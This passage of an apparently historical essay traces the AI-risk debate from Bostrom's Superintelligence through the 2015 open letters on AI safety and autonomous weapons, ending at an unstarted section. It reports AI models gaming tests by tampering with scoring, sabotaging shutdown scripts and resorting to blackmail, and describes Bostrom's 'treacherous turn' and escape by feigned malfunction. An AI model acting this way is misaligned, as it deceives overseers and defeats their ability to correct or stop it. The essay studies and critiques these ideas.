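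The argument therefore depends on recalcitrance, which nobody could measure. Hanson had already argued that progress comes from many small innovations in many places. Khatchadourian added that no programmer had ever written code that could substantially improve itself, and that a machine might still need to learn slowly from experience. Bostrom replied that recalcitrance could be low near human level, because the machine's owners could buy more hardware and a machine that understood what it read could learn from the whole internet.

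He also thought people exaggerate the differences in human intelligence. They put a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale, but the two have almost identical brains. Even the changes that separate people from chimpanzees can't be very complicated, because they took only about 250,000 generations. Researchers might therefore spend decades getting a machine to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and pass Einstein shortly afterwards. This argument is a good reason not to expect a long pause at human level, but it doesn't show that the last stretch would take days instead of years.

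Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" implies that a machine could understand what its makers had meant and still have no reason to care, because knowing what someone wants isn't the same as wanting it too. This contradicts a common reply to the paperclip story, that a truly intelligent machine would see how stupid its goal was. The book includes a small real example, a program from 1981 called Eurisko that taught itself a naval war game. It fielded thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and decisively beat its human opponents in a national tournament. Its opponents had the rules changed, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships.

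The weakness of the thesis is that it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. For there to be a danger, some of the bad combinations must also be likely, and engineers don't choose goals at random. Bostrom answered that a crude goal is much easier to program than a good one, so a team in a hurry would tend to install the crude one.

Bostrom took the claim that AI systems would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown largely from Omohundro's "drives" and renamed it instrumental convergence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had objected in 2012 that people might build tools instead of agents. A tool would work like a map program, which displays the best route and leaves the driving to you. Bostrom was not sure this was safer, since a system that only answers questions might still contain processes that act like an agent. He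 gave Khatchadourian the example of asking such a system whether a DeLorean could become a time machine. To test its ideas, the system might break into a police computer and have a DeLorean impounded. The example is partly a joke, and it assumes that the tool can already act on the world, which Karnofsky wanted to avoid. A better reply to Karnofsky is that people will pay more for a machine that does a job than for one that only explains how to do it.

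Bostrom doubted that people could simply switch off a superintelligent machine. In his TED talk, he asked why the chimpanzees hadn't switched off humanity. They had reasons to, but people can foresee threats and plan around them, and he argued that a superintelligence could too. It might find a bug in the software that confined it, or pretend to malfunction so that the programmers would open it up.

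Bostrom's remaining claim was that people must work out how to control a superintelligent machine before they build it. Engineers normally make things safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing the fault, and it is hard to see how anyone could design safeguards for a machine nobody has invented. Bostrom conceded in the talk that some of the work might have to wait until people knew how the machine would be built. But he thought trial and error could mislead them badly. A weak machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well, since its makers would otherwise correct it, and would show its real goals only when it was strong enough to win. He called this the "treacherous turn". The argument is awkward because it makes good behaviour weak evidence of good goals, so almost no test could reassure someone who fully accepted it.

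He hoped to build a machine that would use its intelligence to learn what people value and would be motivated to act on those values. He was "fairly optimistic" that this could work. When an audience member at the Royal Society told him that nobody could contain such a machine, he complained that people thought the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and that both views excused them from doing anything.

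Bostrom's argument works even with low probabilities. Khatchadourian describes a calculation in which Bostrom gives a one per cent chance to a future of trillions of digital minds. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is then worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. Rees had similarly multiplied tiny chances by enormous losses. The stakes in such calculations outweigh everything else, so the calculations can't be used to separate real dangers from invented ones. Someone who puts the risk at five per cent can worry about it without relying on such calculations.

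### What the experts expected

Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller also surveyed four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013, using a short questionnaire described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive and whether it would be good for humanity. They defined the term as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

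| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
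| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

Across all four groups, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of such a machine by 2022 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The median respondent also gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty, so most did not expect the sudden jump that alarmed Yudkowsky.

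In his TED talk Bostrom called the respondents "some of the world's leading A.I. experts". That description fits the 29 most-cited authors, but about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that he or Müller had organised. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of these conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether other sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to settle the question. They also excluded anyone who ticked "never" from each median. For the 90 per cent date, 28 people did so, which makes the median of 2075 earlier than it should be.

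The bias affects the estimates of danger much more than the dates. The most-cited authors gave dates close to everyone else's, but they thought an existential catastrophe only a third as likely as people at the general AI conferences did. Even so, their estimate of 8 per cent is remarkably high for leading members of a profession to give for their own work. AI Impacts ran a far larger survey in October 2023, with 2,778 replies but a response rate of only 15 per cent. Its definition was stricter, since machines had to beat people at every task, but respondents still gave even odds of this by 2047.

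### The statements and the headlines

The first of the famous warnings came out before the book. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The *Huffington Post* ran it on 19 April 2014 as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", according to Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* (2014). On 1 May it appeared in the *Independent* with Hawking's name at the start of the headline, and that version spread. In the Swedish blog post *Transcendence trailer*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) guessed that Tegmark was the actual writer, because the text was so similar to an earlier piece by Tegmark. The four were also not independent voices, since all except Wilczek were advisers to the new Cambridge centre (Moss, 2014).

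The Independent article *Stephen Hawking* is quite balanced. The four thought AI might help end war, disease and poverty. They mentioned autonomous weapons as a near-term problem and lost jobs as a later one, before turning to machines that redesign themselves. They wrote that if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, people wouldn't just promise to leave the lights on, but that this was roughly how people were treating AI. They asked for more research and didn't ask anyone to stop developing AI.

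The website io9 reported this as "Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'". Klee complained in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization* that readers would miss the word "could". The headline made a worse error by presenting A.I. itself as the possible mistake, when the four had meant dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction.

In early August, Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message, he said he hoped people were not merely the "boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. Musk's recommendation gave the book free publicity before its US release, which was due on 1 September according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*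 (2014).

Musk hadn't mentioned robots, but reporters added them to the story. Pasick (2014) quoted both messages accurately, but under the headline *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* said that the book "involves a robot uprising". Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) did better and quoted Bostrom's own advice to be "scared about the right things".

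On 24 October, an audience member at an aeronautics conference at MIT asked Musk about AI. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably that". He was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He then compared AI researchers to the man in the story with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure he can control the demon.

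Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon made the headlines, including that of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* put Musk's guess about AI ahead of two dangers that were killing people that week. The article also reported his request for regulation, the only thing he said that a government could have acted on, but it's hard to find a headline that mentioned it. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) added that Musk had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build a machine that thinks like a person, and that he said he did so to keep an eye on the field.

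On 2 December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", which became his most quoted sentence. He was answering a question about new software that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported this fairly, including his view that the simple forms of AI so far had been very useful. It also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* presented the same interview as a warning about "the robot revolution". Hawking gave no date or probability, and his reason, that machines could redesign themselves faster than people evolve, was Good's argument from 1965. He was a cosmologist with no special knowledge of AI, and the sentence was reported around the world because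 he had said it.

In his March 2015 TED talk, Bostrom joked that every newspaper article about the future of AI came with the same Hollywood picture. He asked the audience to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future towards some goal. The talk is the best short version of his argument, and it includes the optimism that the headlines had left out. But at sixteen minutes, it requires far more attention than the phrase "summoning the demon".

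### The sceptics

Most AI researchers who spoke up were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the Asilomar panel and by 2015 led research at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no realistic path from the programs of the day to a machine with a will of its own, and thought talk of evil robots distracted people from the jobs that software would take. Russell later answered that a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His reply is a good one because several companies were trying to build such a machine by 2015.

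*The Myth Of AI*, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, appeared on the website Edge in November 2014 with replies from many scientists and writers. Lanier compared belief in AI to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god but actually serve an elite. He argued, for instance, that translation software depends on huge numbers of sentences written by human translators, and that calling the result an artificial mind makes it easier not to pay them. He was right about the translators, and writers and artists have since taken AI companies to court over much the same grievance. But a machine built from other people's work could still be dangerous, so his argument doesn't answer Bostrom.

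The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in the same discussion that people predicting disaster were projecting a domineering male psychology onto AI. He asked why AI shouldn't develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. This supports Bostrom's argument more than it weakens it, because Pinker also separates intelligence from motives, and the paperclip machine is dangerous because it needs metal, even though it has no desire to dominate anyone.

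MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* excerpts an essay in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned against mistaking performance for competence. When a program labels a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy", as a person would, people assume that it also knows what a person knows about babies, which programs in 2014 plainly didn't. Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years.

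Bostrom's allies felt that few of these critics had read the relevant work, and MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) suggested that they hadn't had time to. Edge published nearly 200 essays when it made thinking machines the subject of its annual question, according to Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015). Bostrom's own essay, *A Difficult Topic* (2015), complained that people form an opinion on the subject too quickly. Open Philanthropy had looked for good arguments that the risk wasn't worth preparing for, and it found the ones on Edge representative and largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many of them attacked a conscious, resentful machine that Bostrom had never described.

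The objection about time was harder to dismiss. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Russell answered with an example from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that it is unsafe to say confidently that a technology will never arrive, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough soon, since experts have also promised technologies that nobody delivered.

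In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, published a survey in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat. He had asked 193 fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni concluded that for 92.5 per cent of the respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

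Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anybody whether superintelligence was a threat. His dates also didn't conflict with Müller and Bostrom's, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 would have ticked "more than 25 years". They added that Bostrom had never claimed it was imminent, and that more than half of the most-cited authors in his survey had seen at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome. Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because Etzioni's survey was useful evidence about timing but not about the threat, which was the subject of the headline.

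### The five claims in 2026

The claim that such machines are possible now looks much stronger. Etzioni told Khatchadourian in 2015 that nobody responsible expected "anything remotely like A.I." in the next five to ten years. Ten years later, programs could hold a conversation, write software and reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had told Bostrom in 2015 that he did not expect such machines before 2070. In 2023 he left Google, warned the public about the danger and said they might be only five to twenty years away. Machines still cannot do most human professions, many of which involve manual work, but 2040 no longer looks like a date that only enthusiasts would predict.

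Predictions about the speed of AI progress have a mixed record. No system has gone from human level to vastly superhuman in days, and ability has risen over years at several companies that copy one another, much as Hanson expected. But Bostrom's point that AI could pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein has held up rather well. In 2020 the best language model usually got four-digit sums wrong, and the Olympiad scores came five years later. AI also writes much of the code at the companies that build it, so part of the feedback in Bostrom's equation now exists. Nobody knows how hard further improvements will be, which Bostrom called recalcitrance.

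The idea that intelligence and goals vary independently has survived as a principle, but Bostrom's picture of a careless programmer typing in a crude goal now looks dated. Today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing and usually understand what people mean by a request, but they don't always do it. In June 2025 the research group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring. When METR asked the model ten times whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. In another experiment that year, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model stayed about as capable as before but behaved much more nastily, and began to praise the enslavement of humanity in unrelated conversations.

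Open Philanthropy recounts that Bostrom also imagined a machine with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The machine turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, including the people who wanted the answer. The programs that reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad show that a machine can be very good at mathematics without trying to seize everything that would help, which is roughly what Karnofsky had hoped for. It would be rash to assume the same of a much more powerful agent.

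There is also some direct evidence on shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research gave o3 a series of problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional firm that planned to replace them, and many resorted to blackmail. These situations were contrived, and models trained on many stories about rebellious computers may be imitating them instead of reasoning from a goal as Omohundro described. That difference may matter little to an engineer who needs to switch the model off.

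Companies built powerful systems and developed ways of controlling them along the way, rather than beforehand. Most of the practical methods came from experiments on real models, which counts against the idea that the work had to happen in the abstract. But those methods are still imperfect, and the companies have not waited for better ones. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. That goes further than Bostrom, who had told the Royal Society that it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity.

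## The two open letters of 2015

By the end of 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned newspaper readers about AI, but neither was an AI researcher, and most of the researchers who spoke up were unimpressed. In 2015 thousands of researchers signed at least one of two open letters. The signatories asked in January for research on keeping AI safe and useful, and in July for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

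The Future of Life Institute hosted both letters. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had co-signed Hawking's newspaper article, founded the institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and three others. Volunteers still ran it in 2015.

### The meeting in Puerto Rico

About 80 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with funding from Jaan Tallinn. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the Asilomar panel in 2009, helped organise the meeting, as did Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind. The guests included people of the kind the panel had left out, such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge and Wendell Wallach, who had complained that nobody from machine ethics sat on the panel.

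The programme, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was broad. Michael Osborne spoke in a session on jobs, and Heather Roff of ICRAC spoke in one on law and ethics. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky and Vinge then joined a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. The organisers set aside two hours every afternoon for "free play" and discussion on the beach.

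The organizers kept journalists out so that people would speak candidly, and nobody could share a guest's remarks without permission. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, they did not announce the meeting until it was over. Horvitz and Selman had good reason to be careful after the front-page headline of 2009. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell how much the guests disagreed or who changed their mind.

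Researchers who studied discrimination were missing from the San Juan meeting, although the first workshop on fairness in machine learning had met in Montreal only weeks earlier. The programme had no session on discrimination, and neither Latanya Sweeney nor the workshop's organisers appear in the group photograph.

### A research agenda that sceptics could sign

The January letter is a few paragraphs long. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, reported over 70 signers on 11 January in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). A week later there were more than 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000.

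Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has an odd mixture of signatories. They include Yudkowsky, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning (Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio), and Oren Etzioni, who would argue the following year that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. They could all agree that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter refers to "potential pitfalls" but does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

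An attached research agenda gave the details. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), began with economics. They proposed studying which jobs machines would take first, whether figures such as GDP would still measure prosperity, and how people without work could flourish. On law, they noted that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits instead of being thanked. On autonomous weapons they only asked questions, including whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban on such weapons.

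The agenda's computer science covers four ways in which a system can go wrong.

| Problem | What researchers should find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | How to prove that a system meets its specification | A proof that the core of an operating system will not crash |
| Validity | How to make sure the specification is what people want | A robot vacuum cleaner that finds a loophole in its instructions |
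| Security | How to stop outsiders from manipulating the system | Software that detects intruders |
| Control | How people can correct the system once it is running | A self-driving car that hands over to its driver |

The vacuum cleaner example from Russell and Norvig's textbook shows why a proof isn't enough. If engineers tell the machine to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can raise its total by repeatedly emptying its container onto the carpet and cleaning up the same dirt. An engineer could prove that the machine follows its instruction perfectly. The mistake is in the instruction, which should have been about how clean the floor is. A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine's surroundings, so it offers no protection when those assumptions are wrong.

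Russell and colleagues then applied the same four headings to much more capable machines. Omohundro had argued that a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, so they wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction. Because nobody can write down everything people value, they suggested machines that infer what people want from their behavior. They also described a mathematical obstacle for programs that rewrite themselves. Such a program ought to prove that its successor will reason reliably, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't, in the obvious way, prove this about another system as powerful as itself.

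These were the problems MIRI studied, and LeCun and Etzioni had endorsed an agenda that included them. Russell and colleagues made a deliberately modest case for the work, writing that the chance of such machines need only be "non-negligible" to justify a small investment, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. Someone who expected human-level AI in two hundred years but wanted safer cars could sign, as could someone who expected it in twenty.

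This makes the signatures hard to interpret. GiveWell, which had sent someone to the meeting, admitted that it could not tell whether the signers thought loss of control was worth researching. It wrote that if they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and if they didn't, they had signed without really engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern. The second inference is weak, because signatures that are grounds for worry whatever the signers meant are not much evidence about the danger. The letter did show that a leading AI researcher could now be publicly associated with the subject without embarrassment.

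### Machines that could see

Selman used his slides in San Juan to explain why opinion had moved since 2009. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had begun to work, after more than fifty years of trying. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. A program could plan a way around a chair if somebody supplied the chair's position, but robots could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, which won the desert race of 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once software could recognise objects in camera images, the methods developed over previous decades became useful in ordinary rooms and streets.

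The improvement came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by adjustable connections. During training, a computer feeds the network a labelled photograph, compares the output with the label, and adjusts each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of repetitions, the early layers usually respond to edges and textures, and later ones to things like wheels or faces.

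Selman noted that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an annual contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Allowed five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the next best entry. Google, Facebook and Baidu then invested on a scale that Selman called unprecedented in the field.

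He also admitted that researchers had not seen this coming, and that many had given up on neural networks. This surprise did not mean that the next advance was close, and Selman listed common sense as a serious unknown. In his example, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the program has to work out that "it" refers to the table. Today's language models can easily interpret such sentences.

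Selman gave no figures for how many researchers had changed their minds, and he saw no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could seal their laboratories, but AI had no obvious equivalent. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate program that monitors the system while it runs.

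### Musk's ten million dollars

At the end of the meeting, Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, who shared $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The round was worth three or four times what MIRI and Bostrom's institute together spent in a year.

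The grant winners were nearly as varied as the signers. Several teams, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, worked on machines that learn human preferences by observation. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. MIRI got money for its work on superintelligence, Roff for a study of meaningful human control over weapons, and Bostrom for a new centre on AI policy. The grants mattered most because they paid ordinary computer science departments to work on problems that few besides two small charities had studied before.

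Conn wrote that few AI researchers were thinking about safety before San Juan and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. The institute is not a neutral judge of its own meeting, but the number of grant applications supports the claim that interest had grown, even if some academics applied mainly for the money.

Musk also put money into building AI. On 11 December 2015 he and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, joined several researchers in announcing OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. It aimed to develop AI for the benefit of everyone and to publish most of its work. Sutskever, who had been in San Juan and had signed the January letter, became its research director. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift for safety research, but less than a fifth of the pledged money arrived as donations.

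OpenAI's founders hoped that sharing AI widely would stop one company or government from controlling it. Bostrom pointed out the following year that openness could also intensify a race, since competitors would all start from the same place and any that slowed down for safety would fall behind. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, became much more secretive, and is now one of the leading companies in that race. Its founders went from warning about superintelligence to trying to build it, the reverse of the Singularity Institute's path.

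### The July letter against autonomous weapons

The second letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, released it on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), and the argument runs like this:

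1. Weapons that choose their own targets will be feasible within years, not decades. An example is a small armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a certain description.
2. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no expensive or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them.
3. If any major power pushes ahead, an arms race is "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
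4. Weapons made in such numbers will reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. They are ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group.
5. The public may blame AI as a whole and lose its benefits. Most AI researchers don't want to build weapons, just as most chemists don't want to build chemical ones.

The signers therefore asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

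The fourth step of this argument gets stronger as the technology improves, unlike the claim that robots can't tell civilians from fighters. A warlord planning ethnic cleansing would want a machine that recognises people accurately. This step was the researchers' most useful contribution to the debate.

The third step is more of an assertion, but some evidence for it soon appeared. In March 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, said that his country would not let a machine decide to kill. He added that if a competitor was more willing to do so, the Americans would have to decide how to compete. Sauer (2016) quoted both remarks in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*.

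"Meaningful human control" is as vague in this request as it is elsewhere, and the request also leaves unclear which weapons count as "offensive". The word presumably excludes guns like the Phalanx, but an army can use the same robot tank to defend a town or to attack one.

The fifth step concerns the profession's reputation, which Russell took seriously. He told the American broadcaster NPR that South Korea's border sentries could track a person two miles away and, in automatic mode, would fire without approval. He found the idea repulsive and feared that it would turn people against robots in general. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reported that Bengio also supported a ban, even though he was wary of scare stories about AI and worried about people attacking researchers.

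Signatures came in quickly. The first count below is from Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), the second is from Walsh's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* in The Conversation, and the third is from the weapons campaign's *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Other signers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2015 | More than 1,700 | More than 11,000 |
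| 14 August 2015 | More than 2,700 | Not given |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | More than 17,000 |

The number of signers has since passed 34,000. About six in seven signers were not researchers, which reporters often missed. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* described nearly 14,000 signers as "prominent thinkers and leading robotics researchers". The 3,000 researchers who signed were still a large number for a field of that size, and they included the head of DeepMind and 21 of his colleagues.

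### Could a ban work?

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, published a reply within days, arguing that a ban could not work because the technology was too useful. Companies that want to deliver parcels by drone need aircraft that fly further, carry more and steer themselves, and armies want the same. He had made a similar case in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, after *Losing Humanity* came out.

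Ackerman also thought that armed robots might be safer than armed people. A robot can check whether a person has a weapon, whether it is pointing at the robot and whether it has fired. He argued that you would be better off letting a self-driving car drive if it were only 5 per cent more likely than you to keep you safe. Likewise, if robots could reduce casualties in war, people might have a duty to develop them. To the worry that robots make it easier to start a war, he replied that this had been true of weapons ever since somebody threw a rock instead of a punch.

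Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine in early August. They noted that the treaty on chemical weapons has stopped most countries from manufacturing them in bulk, even though it is still possible to build them. The signers were worried about mass production. On safety, they objected that Ackerman imagined the same armies fighting the same wars with better equipment. They argued that it is inconsistent to claim that the trained soldiers of law-abiding countries break the rules so often that robots would do better, while assuming that dictators and terrorists will use robots only within the rules.

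Their second answer is very good. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* made the related point that software able to tell civilians from fighters could just advise human soldiers, and would help only if their commanders cared about civilians. A car's owner and its manufacturer both want nobody to get hurt, which is not true in a war.

The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker. An inspector can visit a chemical plant, but Sauer, who wanted a ban, admitted that full autonomy may depend on a software switch, and asked how anyone could tell whether it was on. The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015), an article announcing the letter, made the smaller and more defensible claim that under a ban terrorists could still try to develop the weapons but could not just buy them. Even that has become less reassuring as drones and recognition software have become cheap.

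Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher and philosopher, had supported ICRAC and the campaign early on. But in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". He argued that robots don't really kill without human intervention, because people build them and send them out, and that armies already had weapons of the kind in question. Walsh replied that critics never explained where an arms race would end. Ronald Arkin again called an outright ban premature.

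George Dvorsky, who had signed the letter and wrote the Gizmodo article, complained that Ackerman had ignored the words "beyond meaningful human control". His complaint was fair, but he then moved from the danger of cheap quadcopters to a very different one, describing superhuman AI systems trying to outwit each other while people watched from the sidelines.

### Headlines, alarmism and new allies

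Several leading researchers signed both letters, among them Etzioni, LeCun, Horvitz and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, but the letters worked very differently.

| | January letter | July letter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | More research on AI that is robust and beneficial | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Who would have to act | Researchers and funders | Governments, by treaty |
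| Signers | More than 8,000 by about the end of the year, from Yudkowsky to Etzioni | About 3,000 researchers and 17,000 others by January 2016 |
| Coverage | Reports around the world, but few that discussed the agenda | More than 1,800 articles, by the campaign's count |
| Effect | 37 grants within six months | New support for the campaign, but no treaty |

The request for research was much easier to satisfy than the request for a ban on autonomous weapons, because one wealthy donor could pay for research, while a ban needed the consent of governments that might want the weapons.

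An intern at Human Rights Watch counted 1,821 articles in about forty languages. The count is somewhat inflated, because the list in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) includes stories about a question-and-answer session Hawking was holding on Reddit, some of them published before the letter came out, and counts a single wire story many times. Still, the coverage was enormous by the campaign's standards. Most headlines were about Musk and Hawking, though neither had written the letter. The *Mirror* attributed a warning about "racist killer robots" to Hawking, and BuzzFeed said the two men wanted to save people from the Terminators.

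Such headlines helped provoke accusations of alarmism. In January 2016, after a public vote, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had spread fear of an AI apocalypse. Its president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking and argued that their warnings would discourage investment in a technology that could do a lot of good.

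The charge fits Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the letters. The January signers asked for more AI research and predicted no apocalypse, while the July signers worried about weapons that people would build and use on purpose. Russell and colleagues wrote that they "vigorously contest" the label "anti-AI", which others had attached to their agenda. But researchers who invite Musk to sign also get the headlines he attracts, and they had chosen to accept some of the confusion.

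The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had worked for this support. In January 2015 Steve Goose went to an AI conference in Texas to debate Arkin, Human Rights Watch's director spoke to AI experts at Davos, and Roff made the case in San Juan. Until July, most of the campaign's technical experts had been ICRAC academics, whom an opponent could dismiss as professional critics. After that, it could also cite people building the technology, including 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics societies. Walsh joined its delegation at the UN in New York that October. When reporters wrote mainly about famous men, the campaign published a list of prominent women who had signed.

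Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that Walsh had hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along". In November the CCW's members agreed to a third week of talks and allowed the meeting to recommend further work, which the campaign's review of the year, *2015* (2015), called a noteworthy improvement. Bolivia, Ghana, Palestine and Zimbabwe joined the governments calling for a ban during 2015. None of the four was likely to start the arms race that the researchers feared, and it is hard to say whether the letter influenced any of these decisions. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Russell wrote that the weapons were already in use in some conflicts and that the United States and Russia were blocking any discussion of a treaty.

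## What newspapers and surveys show about public concern

The campaign counted 1,821 articles about killer robots in 2015, but this measures press coverage rather than readers' opinions. People may have become more worried about AI in these years, or they may only have heard more about it. Pollsters would have had to ask the same question more than once to show a change in opinion, and hardly anyone did.

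### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

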